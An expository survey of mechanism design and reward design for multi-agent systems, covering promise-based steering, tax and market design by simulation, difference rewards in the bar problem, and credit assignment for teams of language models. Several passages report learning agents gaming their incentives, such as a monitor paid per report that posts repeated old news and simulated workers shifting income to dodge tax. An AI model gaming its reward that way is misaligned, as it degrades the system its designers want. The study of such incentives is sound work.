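The designer also needs the agents to pay what they owe. *Diagon* (2026), a programmable labour market where AI agents post contracts and submit sealed bids for them, measures how often a completed job earns less than 95 per cent of the winning bid, and how often this happens when the work met an objective standard.

### Steering a game with promises

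Some would-be designers cannot set the rules. A broker cannot rewrite an auction house's procedures, and a network manager cannot simply replace the protocols that everyone's machines already use. Monderer and Tennenholtz asked what such an outsider can achieve by promising to pay agents if certain outcomes occur. The outsider cannot forbid an action, punish anyone or collect a fee, but it must be able to see which actions the agents took, and they must trust it to pay.

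In their example, two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same server, each gets half as much. A's utility again comes first in each cell.

| | B uses fast | B uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **A uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The agents are in equilibrium whenever they use different servers, but both prefer the fast server and may both choose it. The outsider promises A an extra 10 if both choose fast, and promises B an extra 10 if both choose slow. If B chooses fast, A now gets 13 from fast and 4 from slow. If B chooses slow, A gets 6 from fast and 2 from slow, so fast is dominant for A. Slow is dominant for B, who gets 4 from slow and 3 from fast if A chooses fast, and 12 from slow and 6 from fast if A chooses slow. A therefore chooses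 fast, B chooses slow, and the outsider pays nothing. Promises of 1 to A and 4 to B would have been enough.

A set of promises is a k-implementation of a desired result if agents who avoid dominated actions must produce that result and the outsider never has to pay more than k when they do. For a single joint action z in a finite game, where every agent has at least two actions, the lowest possible k is

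k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)]

Each term is the most that agent i could gain if it alone deviated from z. The outsider has to match that gain with a payment it will really make, since z is the joint action that will occur. It can promise as much as it likes for every other joint action, since those won't occur. If z is a Nash equilibrium, every term is 0 and the outsider can bring about z without paying anything.

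In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect could gain 2 by abandoning mutual silence, so an outsider who can only offer gifts must pay each of them 2, or 4 in total, to keep them silent. Silence raises the sum of their utilities from 2 to 6, so an outsider who cares only about that sum just breaks even. The programmer of two artificial suspects got the same result without paying anything by rewriting their rewards. An authority with the power to fine could do so too, since a fine of 3 for confessing would make silence dominant and nobody would ever have to pay it.

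Private information can make a result impossible to achieve. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe an agent who chooses between two actions, Up and Down. In one situation, the agent gets 0 from Up and 7 from Down, and the outsider wants Up. In another, the agent gets 5 from Up and 4 from Down, and the outsider wants Down. The outsider can't tell which situation the agent is in, so it has to make the same promises in both. No budget is large enough to get both results, because the first requires the bonus for Up to exceed the bonus for Down by at least 7, while the second requires the bonus for Down to exceed the bonus for Up by at least 1.

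Exceptions include some equilibria of VCG auctions, which the outsider can bring about at no cost without knowing the bidders' values. Computation is also an obstacle, because finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard when the outsider would accept any of several joint actions. No known method solves every large case quickly.

### The two-level problem

VCG payments and promises come from formulas. For a road network or a tax system, the designer often has no formula and has to search. Chen and colleagues state the problem in a general form:

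choose θ to maximise J(θ, π*(θ)), subject to U_h(θ, π*(θ)) ≥ Ū_h for every person h

θ stands for everything the designer can set, such as tolls or trading rules, and π*(θ) is how the agents behave once they have adapted to those settings. J is the system objective. The constraint requires each person's result, U_h, to be at least a reference level Ū_h, such as their result under the existing rules.

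Suppose drivers can choose between a motorway that always takes 60 minutes and a short cut that takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it. Without a toll, they all take the short cut, because it is never slower, and everyone travels for 60 minutes. If the short cut has a toll worth t minutes to each driver, people use it until its travel time plus t equals 60, so the share using it is x = 1 − t/60. The average travel time is 60(x² + 1 − x), which is lowest when x = 1/2. The city should therefore set t = 30, which lowers the average to 45 minutes.

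The drivers are no better off at that point. Those on the motorway still spend 60 minutes, and the others spend 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30. The city collects the entire gain. If it returns the money in equal shares, each driver gains the equivalent of 15 minutes.

When nobody can write down π*(θ), a designer can simulate it. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) gave simulated agents an "intrinsic" reward that the designer couldn't change, plus an incentive that the designer could. An inner loop trained the agents by reinforcement learning until their behaviour settled under the current incentives. An outer loop scored the result, subtracting the weighted cost of the incentives, and used Bayesian optimisation to choose which incentives to try next. Bayesian optimisation uses past trials to estimate the scores of untested settings, then tests the most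 promising one. This reduces the number of trials, each of which requires retraining all the agents. After 150 outer rounds on a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads modelled on part of London, the method had found tolls on three roads that reduced congestion. In another simulation, it moved 2,000 agents close to a target distribution.

Mguni and colleagues assumed that the designer knew the agents' intrinsic rewards or had a good approximation of them. A year earlier, Ratliff and Fiez's *Adaptive Incentive Design* (2018) considered a planner that knew only the general form of each agent's cost function and had to learn its parameters. After each round, the planner compared the agents' choices with its predictions, corrected its estimates, and set new incentives intended to make the choices it wanted an equilibrium. Ratliff and Fiez proved that this process converges under certain conditions,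 including that the planner's assumed form is correct.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known system of this kind, which was built to design income taxes. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, and each learned to balance income against effort. A planner set the tax rate for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally. Its objective was equality multiplied by productivity, and it could see the workers' incomes but not their skills or utility functions. The planner and workers learned at the same time, so each had to adapt as the other changed, and Zheng and colleagues had to train them in two phases to keep the process stable.

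The learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher on that objective than a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the simulated workers learned to shift income between tax periods to avoid tax. In experiments with paid online participants, however, the AI-designed taxes did only about as well as the Saez formula at balancing equality and productivity, though they did better on a measure that gave more weight to people with low incomes. Simulations can therefore help identify which taxes are worth testing, but they do not reliably predict how much those taxes will achieve.

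*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this line of work the template for mechanism design by simulation. It lists successors from 2025 and 2026 that study auctions for the right to act, labour markets with repeated bidding, and competition between agents that must pay for their own computing.

### Designing a whole market

In *The Market Is the Reward*, published in November 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating the market in which trading agents operate as fixed. A market's payoff rule is the reward from which such agents learn, so whoever sets the rule also shapes their training. Chen and colleagues propose designing the parts of a market together for a declared objective, and they tested this in a simulation after pre-registering their hypotheses and measures.

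Each simulated world was a prediction market with up to 60 contracts, which paid out according to whether a certain dataset appeared within 12 days. Ten principals had strong agents trading for them, and ten had weak agents, which treated repeated news as new evidence. Another ten participants traded slowly for themselves. A sponsor with a budget of 400 paid for a monitor that looked for news, a market maker that always offered a price, and a reviewer that settled doubtful contracts. The sponsor also chose the trading rule. Under continuous trading, agents acted before slow traders at every step, while batch clearing executed all of a step's orders at one price.

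For each contract, the system objective J added the reduction in squared error from the starting estimate to the final price, and subtracted 0.5 if the reviewer settled the contract wrongly.

In the separately tuned design, the monitor maximised its reports, the market maker minimised its losses, the reviewer prepared for the worst case and the exchange sought trading volume. For the joint design, Chen and colleagues searched for the combination of settings with the highest J that kept slow traders' average loss to 2 or less. They tuned both designs on ten worlds and compared them on 40 held-out worlds. Joint design raised J from 2.62 to 4.69, a gain of 79 per cent, and did better in 37 of the 40 worlds.

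Almost all of that gain seems to come from the trading rule. J was 4.69 with batch clearing and 2.53 with continuous trading, slightly below the separately tuned design. Batch clearing also turned the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 into a profit of 9.2. It made no difference when there were no slow traders. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their exchange's preference for continuous trading is an assumption. If an exchange chose batch clearing for its own reasons, joint design would have much less to improve. Real markets may already be moving towards batch clearing. Between 2020 and 2025, the continuous order book's share of certain trading in large companies' shares on Euronext Amsterdam fell from 65 per cent to under 45 per cent, as investors moved to the closing auction.

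Chen and colleagues also used the simulation to test how to pay the monitor. When the sponsor paid for each report, the monitor posted repeats of old news, which used up the reviewer's time. The number of wrongly settled contracts per world was 2.22, compared with 0.80 when the sponsor paid only for new evidence, and it was higher in 34 of the 40 worlds. Chen and colleagues concede that this result follows largely from how they built the simulation. Paying only for new evidence raised J only slightly, from 2.62 to 2.71, although the drop in wrong settlements should by itself have added about 0.7. Price accuracy, summed over the contracts, must therefore have fallen by about 0.6.

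Chen and colleagues found that the gain from tuning the monitor and the reviewer together fell from 3.0 when evidence was irrelevant to settling contracts to −0.3 when it was most useful. They had predicted that the gain would rise, because they expected evidence to reduce the need for review. Their explanation is that a reviewer prepared for the worst case still benefits from any evidence that turns up, so it doesn't need to plan around the monitor.

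The gain from improving one part did depend on the order in which the parts were improved. Making the market maker ideal added 0.37 to J if it was the first improvement and nothing if it was the last. Better information added 0.09 if it came first and 0.33 if it came last, so a designer who tested each part alone would have misjudged the value of both.

For six of the held-out worlds, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read generated news items and estimated the chance that each dataset would appear, while formulas still handled the trading. Batch clearing raised J in all six worlds, by 1.09 on average, but it no longer protected slow traders, whose profit fell by 0.83. The models' estimates were more moderate than those of the formula-based agents, so agents using them did not trade as far ahead of the slow traders. Repeated news hardly affected either model's accuracy, which contradicts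 the assumption that weaker agents count it twice.

The payment rule may also determine how much a better agent is worth. When the sponsor paid the monitor for new evidence, principals with Sonnet earned 12.5 (±2.6) more per run than those with Haiku. When it paid per report, the gap was 2.9 (±3.9), so the choice of model may have made no difference. Six worlds are too few to be sure, and Chen and colleagues call this part a pilot.

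People may not notice such differences. In Project Deal, another Anthropic experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, the same bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was. Participants gave the two models' deals almost the same fairness ratings, 4.06 and 4.05 out of 7. The right to leave a market does little to protect people who can't tell they are doing badly in it.

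### Whether mechanism design solves the inverse problem

Wolpert and Tumer's claim that no neighbouring field addressed the inverse problem is hard to reconcile with this work. Tumer and Wolpert (2004) take a milder position in *A Survey of Collectives*, where they call mechanism design "perhaps the closest field" to theirs. They also define the inverse problem to include both designers who assign the agents' utilities and designers who add incentives to utilities that the agents already have. Mechanism design is a theory of the second kind of designer.

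In the notation of the inverse problem, a designer picks the agents' utilities from an admissible set U. In mechanism design, every member of U has the form

uᵢ(a) = vᵢ(x(a)) − pᵢ(a)

where a is the joint action. The value function vᵢ stays fixed, and the designer searches over the outcome rule x and the payments pᵢ. This is still an inverse problem, but the designer is choosing rules and payments rather than aims.

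One of Tumer and Wolpert's two more specific complaints was that conventional mechanism design deals with human agents, and so cannot handle arbitrary private utilities or an arbitrary system objective. They were partly right about private utilities, because much of the theory depends on utilities being quasi-linear. They were less right about the system objective, because economists had long used the theory to maximise a seller's profit as well as social welfare. The 2022 tutorial *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* describes applications to communication networks, power grids, transport and security systems.

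The other complaint was that learning was not central to mechanism design. That was fair at the time, although the book containing their survey also has a chapter called *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, by Parkes (2004), who later worked on the AI Economist. Simulated learning agents have since become a standard way to test mechanisms.

What remains of the original claim is Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 point that a designer who writes the agents' utilities does not need auctions or other devices to elicit honesty. The programmer of an artificial drummer wrote its reward, so she already knows what it is, and raising it costs her nothing. If she hired human drummers with tastes of their own, she would have to pay them, and they could refuse to play.

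## Rewards chosen by the designer

The simplest reward a designer can choose is a team reward, which gives every agent the full system objective. This worked for the two artificial suspects, but in a large group an agent can learn little from it about the effect of its own action.

### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer look for rewards with two properties, alignment and learnability. A reward gᵢ is aligned with the system objective G if a change in agent i's action raises gᵢ exactly when it raises G, whatever the other agents are doing:

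gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > gᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) if and only if G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are any two actions open to agent i, and a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of all the other agents. The team reward meets this condition because gᵢ equals G. If every agent's reward is aligned, the joint action with the highest G is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent could gain by changing its action only if the change also raised G, which is already at its maximum. Other equilibria may exist, and some may be much worse.

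The designer can instead divide G into shares, one for each agent, that add up to G. Any change that raises every share then raises G, but Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) warn in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* that an agent can lower G by increasing its own share while reducing the others' by more. Their example is the bar problem below.

Learnability compares an agent's influence on its own reward with everyone else's influence on it:

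λᵢ = ‖∂gᵢ/∂aᵢ‖ ÷ ‖∂gᵢ/∂a₋ᵢ‖

The numerator measures how strongly the reward responds to agent i's action, and the denominator measures how strongly it responds to the other agents' actions. These derivatives don't exist when agents choose from a short list of actions. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert therefore use the difference between the average rewards for two actions, divided by the typical spread of rewards around those averages.

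Suppose each of 100 agents chooses 0 or 1, and the team reward G is the sum of their choices. If the other 99 choose by tossing coins, an agent that switches from 0 to 1 raises G by 1, but the coin tosses make G vary with a standard deviation of about 5. To estimate the benefit of choosing 1 with a standard error of 0.5, the agent has to try each action about 200 times. It would need only 18 tries of each in a group of 10, since the number of tries grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group. The other agents are also learning, so their behaviour may change before the agent has finished its estimate.

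In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert compare the team reward to stock options. Options align an employee's interests with the company's, but in a large company she can hardly see how her own work affects the share price. They suggest this is why options are usually more effective in small companies.

### Why the difference reward works

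If cᵢ is agent i's default action, such as doing nothing, its difference reward is

Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The second term does not contain aᵢ. It is therefore the same for every action that agent i might take, and it cancels when the agent compares two of them:

Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

So the difference reward is aligned with G for any default action. A change of action alters the reward by exactly as much as it alters G, which is more than alignment requires.

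The second term removes noise because it also depends on what the other agents do. When the coin-tossers happen to produce a high total, both terms rise by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change. With a default of 0, an agent in that group receives 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0, however the coins fall, so it needs to try each action only once.

The noise cancels completely there because the agents' contributions add up. If the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do, some of their influence remains. Tumer and colleagues note that a system generally can't have rewards that are aligned and also depend only on each agent's own action. The designer can still choose among many aligned rewards. Wolpert and Tumer show in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that agent i's reward is aligned if and only if it is an increasing function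 of G, where the form of that function may depend on anything agent i does not affect.

To calculate the difference reward for an agent that acts over several steps, the designer has to work out what would have happened along the other agents' recorded paths without that agent. Tumer and colleagues describe two agents on a row of six squares, each with two moves. Agent 2 is one step from a token worth 10 and, in the other direction, two steps from a token worth 5. Agent 1 is two steps from the token worth 10 and can't reach the other. If each agent's reward is the value of what it collects, agent 2 takes the 10 and agent 1 collects nothing, for a total of 10. Under the difference reward, agent 2 gets nothing for taking that token, because agent 1 would have collected it anyway. Agent 2 gets 5 for collecting the smaller token, which leaves the larger one for agent 1 and raises the total to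 15.

Tumer and colleagues then put 10 agents on a grid of 100 squares with tokens of varying value. Agents rewarded for their own tokens all chased the most valuable ones, and so did worse than agents that moved at random. Agents with the team reward did better but learned slowly, while those with the difference reward performed almost optimally. With 100 agents on a larger grid, the team reward was even harder to learn from.

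### The bar problem

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go, and the night is crowded. Wolpert and Tumer adapted this into a design problem with 60 agents, each of which chooses one of seven nights every week. A night with y agents has the value

φ(y) = y · exp(−y/3)

and the system objective is the sum of the seven values. An empty bar is worth nothing, a bar with three agents is worth the most, and a packed bar is worth almost nothing. The last column below gives φ(y) − φ(y − 1), the effect of the last agent to join.

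| Agents on the night | Value of the night | Effect of the last agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.027 | +0.310 |
| 3 | 1.104 | +0.077 |
| 4 | 1.054 | −0.049 |
| 7 | 0.679 | −0.133 |
| 8 | 0.556 | −0.123 |
| 9 | 0.448 | −0.108 |
| 10 | 0.357 | −0.091 |
| 42 | 0.00003 | −0.00001 |

Suppose first that each agent maximizes its own enjoyment, which is an equal share of its night's value. On a night with y agents, that share is exp(−y/3), so each agent does best on the least crowded night. The agents spread out as evenly as possible, with nine on each of four nights and eight on each of the other three. No agent can gain by moving, since one that leaves a night of nine for a night of eight is again one of nine. The total value of the seven nights is 4 × 0.448 + 3 × 0.556, or about 3.46.

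The best total is almost twice as high. It comes from putting three agents on each of six nights and the remaining 42 on the seventh, which gives 6 × 1.104, or about 6.62. The seventh night contributes almost nothing, but it keeps 42 agents from crowding the other six. An agent seeking its own enjoyment would leave it, because moving to a night of three would raise the agent's share from almost nothing to exp(−4/3), or 0.264.

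If each agent receives the difference reward, with staying at home as the default, its reward is the figure in the last column for its night. At the even spread, every agent's reward is negative, because the total would be higher if that agent stayed at home. An agent on a night of eight receives −0.123. If it moves to a night of nine, it becomes the tenth person there and receives −0.091, a gain of 0.032. The total rises by the same amount, as the derivation shows. An agent on a night of nine can also gain by moving to another night of nine. The even spread is therefore unstable.

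These moves reinforce one another. Once a night has more than about seven agents, each further arrival does less damage than the one before, so agents in a smaller crowd always gain by joining a larger one. Eventually only one crowd is left, and agents keep joining it until the other nights have three each.

At the best allocation, no agent gains by switching nights. An agent on a night of three receives 0.077 and would get −0.049 by joining another night of three, or about −0.00001 by joining the crowd. An agent in the crowd receives about −0.00001 and would get −0.049 by joining a night of three. This is the only stable arrangement, apart from changes in which agents go on which nights.

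The best allocation would be hard to justify if the agents were people, because 18 of them would get all the enjoyment. The total measures only the sum of their enjoyment, not how it is distributed. Programs have no enjoyment to lose, so the designer can assign 42 of them to a useless night, just as she might leave spare machines switched off.

### Tests of the difference reward

Under the team reward, the best allocation is also the only stable one, because every aligned reward ranks an agent's own moves in the same way. If agents with the team reward do badly in the bar problem, misalignment cannot be the reason. The same is true of difference rewards with other defaults, so the bar problem is a good test of learnability.

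Wolpert and Tumer compared the team reward with difference rewards that used three defaults: staying at home, attending all seven nights, and counting as one-seventh of an attendee every night. An agent could attend only one night a week, so it could not take the last two, but the designer only needs to be able to put a default into the formula for G. Each agent estimated the reward for each night, giving recent weeks the most weight, and chose a night at random, with higher probabilities for nights with higher estimates.

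In averages over 100 runs of 500 weeks, agents with the one-seventh default quickly reached the best total. Those with the stay-at-home default quickly settled on a fairly good total, while those with the team reward or the every-night default did very poorly. The every-night default fails because it adds one imaginary person to each of the six nights the agent did not attend, so the reward depends on attendance on those nights, which the agent did not influence.

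The one-seventh default adds much less of this noise. Its reward is approximately the effect of one more person on the agent's own night minus the average effect across all seven nights. At the even spread, this reward is roughly zero for every night, compared with roughly −0.11 under the stay-at-home default, which makes small differences between nights easier to see. However, the one-seventh default and the team reward require the attendance on all seven nights, while the stay-at-home default requires only the number of others who came on the agent's own night.

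Wolpert and Tumer's calculations suggest that the best default is an agent's average action. To test this, they had agents attend several nights a week. When agents attended six of the seven nights, attending all seven was close to typical, so the every-night default did as well as the average one. The team reward did worse throughout. It was also more sensitive to how much agents experimented, and fell further behind as the group grew from 40 agents to 320.

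The 1999 study by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer gives more exact figures for a larger bar, with 168 agents and an ideal attendance of six. After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, agents seeking their own enjoyment had spread out evenly and scored 3.25. Agents with the team reward scored 6.01, and those with the difference reward scored 13.05. Under the difference reward, six agents attended on each of six nights and 132 on the seventh. The team reward eventually led to the best allocation, but only after about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues estimate that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward.

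The choice of default matters less when the designer can instead subtract the average of G over all the agent's possible actions. Tumer and Wolpert call this the aristocrat utility. They tested it on up to 1,000 agents, each deciding whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set. The goal was to make the devices' errors cancel out. In the largest groups, the aristocrat utility did up to 20 times as well as a simple search. The difference reward with a fixed default improved no faster than random choice as the group grew, so fixing the default in advance can lose much of the advantage.

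The aristocrat utility is difficult to use because its average depends on how likely the agent is to take each action, and those probabilities change once the agent starts learning from the new reward. Tumer and colleagues used a rough approximation on their grid, and it did no better than the simpler difference reward.

### Comparison with the VCG payment

Like the difference reward, the VCG payment leaves an honest agent with its marginal contribution. For VCG, this is the total value minus the best total the others could have had without that agent. Tumer and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to Groves's mechanism and to William Vickrey's proposed road tolls.

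The VCG payment is added to a utility the agent already has, whereas the difference reward replaces the agent's utility. According to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, the VCG mechanism pays an agent everyone else's utility but not its own, because the agent gets its own utility directly.

A bar for people could close this gap with a toll. Someone who joins three others enjoys 0.264 herself, but she reduces their combined enjoyment from 1.104 to 0.791. If the bar charges her 0.313 for that loss, she is left with −0.049, the same reward that the program received for this move. The bar's owner has to know how much people enjoy themselves and collect the money, while the program's designer could write the reward of −0.049 directly.

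That toll, like the difference reward, is calculated as if the three others stay where they are. VCG instead recalculates the best outcome for everybody else. If an agent on a night with three attendees disappeared, the best plan for the remaining 59 would move somebody from the crowd into the empty place, and the total would still be about 6.62. A VCG-style reward in the bar would therefore be G minus 6.62, whatever the other agents did that week.

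Subtracting a constant keeps the reward aligned but removes none of the noise, so agents that learn by trial and error would find the VCG-style reward just as hard to learn from as the team reward. Participants in VCG itself don't have this problem because, if they understand its rules, they can work out that honesty is best before the mechanism runs, without experimenting.

Recalculation can also take a lot of computation, since the mechanism has to solve the whole problem again for each agent. The difference reward requires only one more evaluation of G, and the default it substitutes for the agent's action need not represent the agent's absence. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer (2001) report that the aristocrat utility and a new version of the difference reward did substantially better than the most natural version of the economists' approach,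 in which each agent bears the costs it imposes on others.

### Credit in teams of language models

Developers now train teams of language models in which one model might write a plan, a second carry it out and a third check the result. Often only the final answer is scored, and if every model receives that score, the team faces the same problem as the agents in the bar. Working out what each agent contributed is called credit assignment. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collected 84 works on training such teams and on related subjects up to May 2026. Only one explicitly estimated what an individual message was worth by comparing it with alternatives.

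The agents in the bar choose at the same time, so a designer can ask what would happen if one choice changed and the other 59 stayed fixed. This does not work in these teams, where language models act in a chain and the score depends on the last model's answer. If the plan changed but that answer stayed fixed, the score would never change. The later models therefore have to respond to the new plan, and three methods from 2026 handle that response differently.

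The simplest is CCPO. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested it on pairs of models solving mathematics problems. A Thinker reasons about the problem and a Solver writes the answer. The Solver also answers the problem alone, and the Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's solo score. If the Solver succeeds both times, the Thinker gets no credit, which discourages free-riding. If the Solver succeeds only when working alone, the Thinker's credit is negative. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver instead learns from a mixture of the team and solo scores.

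Li and colleagues compared CCPO with the shared score by training four pairs of models with each. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all four pairs scored higher with CCPO, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Other results were mixed. On AMC23, another competition set, CCPO raised one pair's accuracy from 42.5 to 52.5 per cent and lowered another's from 57.5 to 45. With a different training algorithm, CCPO lowered a third model's MATH500 score from 87.0 to 84.4. Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once and gave CCPO extra scoring calls, so the small gains on MATH500 are weak evidence that its credit signal is better.

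Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote *The Market Is the Reward*, object in *The Trace Is the State* to removing an agent at all to measure credit. A Solver that normally reads the Thinker's plan is in an unfamiliar situation without one, and its solo score partly reflects that. This distortion is the same for every plan the Thinker might have written, so it does not change which plan looks best. But it makes credit hard to compare between agents or between points in the work, and repeating the experiment does not reduce the distortion.

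Their own method, C3, replaces a message instead of removing it. It records a run, goes back to the moment before one agent wrote its message, and has that agent write several alternatives from the same context. The later agents then finish the job from each alternative, usually more than once. The credit for message j is

Aⱼ = Qⱼ − average of Qₖ over the other alternatives k

where Qⱼ is the average final score of the runs that continued from message j. The second term does not depend on message j, so this is a relative of the difference reward in which the agent's own alternatives serve as the default.

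Chen and colleagues call this credit exact, meaning that it is correct on average and only sampling error remains. For the credit to be exact, the record must contain everything that affects what happens next, including tool results and memory. If an agent has changed an outside database, restoring the text will not undo the change, and exactness is no longer guaranteed. Physical robots would meet this condition less easily, which is why earlier methods usually trained a second model, called a critic, to predict the value of an action.

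To compare C3 with a critic trained on the same data, Chen and colleagues continued each alternative message 16 times and ranked the alternatives by their average scores. C3's ranking, based on 4 separate continuations per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference ranking. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3's result was close to the highest that could be expected. The critic's ranking had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference.

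The formula for C3's sampling error has no term for the number of agents. If each of four alternatives gets four continuations, the variance of its credit is a third of the variance of a single run's score, whether the team has two agents or ten. Measurements on six kinds of team were within about 10 per cent of the theory. But C3 ranked the alternatives for a team's first message less consistently in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for that message into two halves and compared the rankings from each. The correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. By ten agents the noise had roughly doubled, but the signal had shrunk more. The choice of first message hardly affected the final score, so even accurate credit estimates couldn't help much.

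Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and allowed every method eight scored runs per problem during training. C3 scored 82.8 per cent on MATH500, averaged over five training runs, compared with 74.5 per cent for training on the shared score and 69.3 per cent for training with a critic. C3 and training on the shared score both scored 93.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of easier problems.

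C3 also needed less text. For each problem, the agents wrote two opening messages and four continuations of each, 10 messages in total, whereas eight separate runs of a two-agent team require 16. In a second experiment with longer answers, C3 used 37 per cent fewer training tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than the critic, but its lead was smaller. It improved on the untrained team by an average of 2.26 points across four benchmarks, compared with 1.17 for the critic, and Chen and colleagues trained only one model with each method.

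Each of C3's continuations needs a score, which is cheap when a program can check the answer but expensive when a person has to judge it or a robot has to carry it out. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid these extra scores by adapting the aristocrat utility to agents that act in sequence. An agent's credit is the expected team reward just after it acts, minus the expected team reward just before:

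Aₖ = E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁]

COSAC estimates both terms in two steps. It first fits a simple formula to the scores the team has already received. In the basic version, this formula assumes that each agent's action adds a fixed amount to the team's reward. COSAC then has the later agents produce imaginary continuations and scores these with the formula. This second step uses computing time but requires no further real scores.

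The formula can be wrong when actions matter only in combination. Deshmukh and colleagues tested it on a game that rewards two agents according to whether their choices match in parity, which no sum of separate contributions can describe. The basic version lost more reward during training than the shared score did (0.144 against 0.104 on a normalised scale). Adding a term for every pair of actions cut the loss to 0.084, but the number of terms grows quickly with the number of agents and actions.

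In simpler simulated games, the shared score did slightly better than COSAC with two agents, but COSAC did better with six or more. With ten agents, the normalised loss was 0.102 for COSAC and 0.125 for the shared score. The theory of learnability predicts this pattern, since the shared score becomes noisier as the team grows.

The tests on language models are less convincing. Four copies of a very small model answered ten science questions in turn and earned a reward only for agreeing on the right answer. COSAC's average reward during training was 0.721, against 0.663 for the shared score. On ten programming tasks, a team of planner, implementer, reviewer and finaliser lost 61 per cent less reward during training with COSAC than with the shared score. But one task accounted for 81 per cent of the improvement, and without it the reduction was 24 per cent. The two methods reached the same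 final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so COSAC seems to have sped up learning rather than improved the finished team.

C3 did badly in Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments. Its loss with ten simulated agents was 0.273, more than twice that of the shared score, and it came last on the science questions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it led by more than eight points on MATH500. The two groups counted C3's scored runs differently, which may explain the conflicting results. In Chen and colleagues' two-agent team, the same eight scored runs supplied credit for both agents, so C3 needed no more scores than the other methods. Deshmukh and colleagues counted a separate set of scored continuations for every agent, which left C3 with fewer training updates for the same budget. Their comparison is probably the better guide for long chains where scores are hard to obtain, and Chen and colleagues'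 for short chains whose answers a program can check.

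## The percussion ensemble as a worked example

Three drummers, A, B and C, play a bar of three beats, and each strikes exactly one beat. The composer wants a rhythm without gaps, so the system objective G is the number of different beats they strike. Of the 27 joint actions, three put everyone on the same beat (G = 1), 18 cover two beats (G = 2), and six, the interlocking patterns, give each drummer a separate beat (G = 3). The rest of this section varies the drummers' utility functions while keeping G the same.

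### Four utility functions

Suppose the drummers are people who prefer the first beat of the bar. Striking it is worth 2 to each of them and striking any other beat is worth 1, whatever the others do. Striking the first beat is therefore the dominant strategy. All three drummers do so, and G, the composer's score, is 1, the lowest value it can take. Yet the drummers' total enjoyment is 6, more than any other pattern would give them.

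If programs play the drums, the composer can replace that taste with a reward of their choosing. Under the team reward, each program receives G. An interlocking pattern gives every program 3, and a program that leaves its beat lowers this to 2, so all six interlocking patterns are equilibria. No other pattern is an equilibrium, because whenever two drummers share a beat, another beat is empty, and one of the two can raise G by moving there.

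A drummer's difference reward is G minus the number of beats the other drummers cover. It is 1 for a drummer alone on a beat and 0 for one who shares a beat. When a drummer switches beats, their reward changes by exactly as much as G does, so the equilibria are the same six patterns.

The composer could also write out the parts, say A on beat one, B on beat two and C on beat three, and reward each program with 1 for playing its part and 0 for anything else. Each program then has a dominant action and needs no information about the others.

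The table compares the four on a faulty bar, in which A and B both strike beat one, C strikes beat two and nobody strikes beat three.

| Utility function | A, B and C receive | B receives after moving to beat three | Equilibria without random choice | G in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own taste | 2, 2, 1 | 1 | all on beat one | 1 |
| Team reward | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | six interlocking patterns | 3 |
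| Difference reward | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | the same six | 3 |
| Written part | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | the written pattern | 3 |

The written part requires the composer to already have the score. It otherwise looks like the best of the four, since its only equilibrium is perfect and it requires no coordination. With the team reward, the composer only has to recognise a full bar when she hears one, and the programs find a way to produce it.

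The written-part reward also works badly when an agent fails. If C's program breaks and always strikes beat one, A and B keep to their parts and beat three stays empty. A could fill it but would lose its reward of 1. Under the team reward or the difference reward, A would gain by moving to beat three. The written-part reward is therefore not aligned with G, even though its only equilibrium is the best possible bar.

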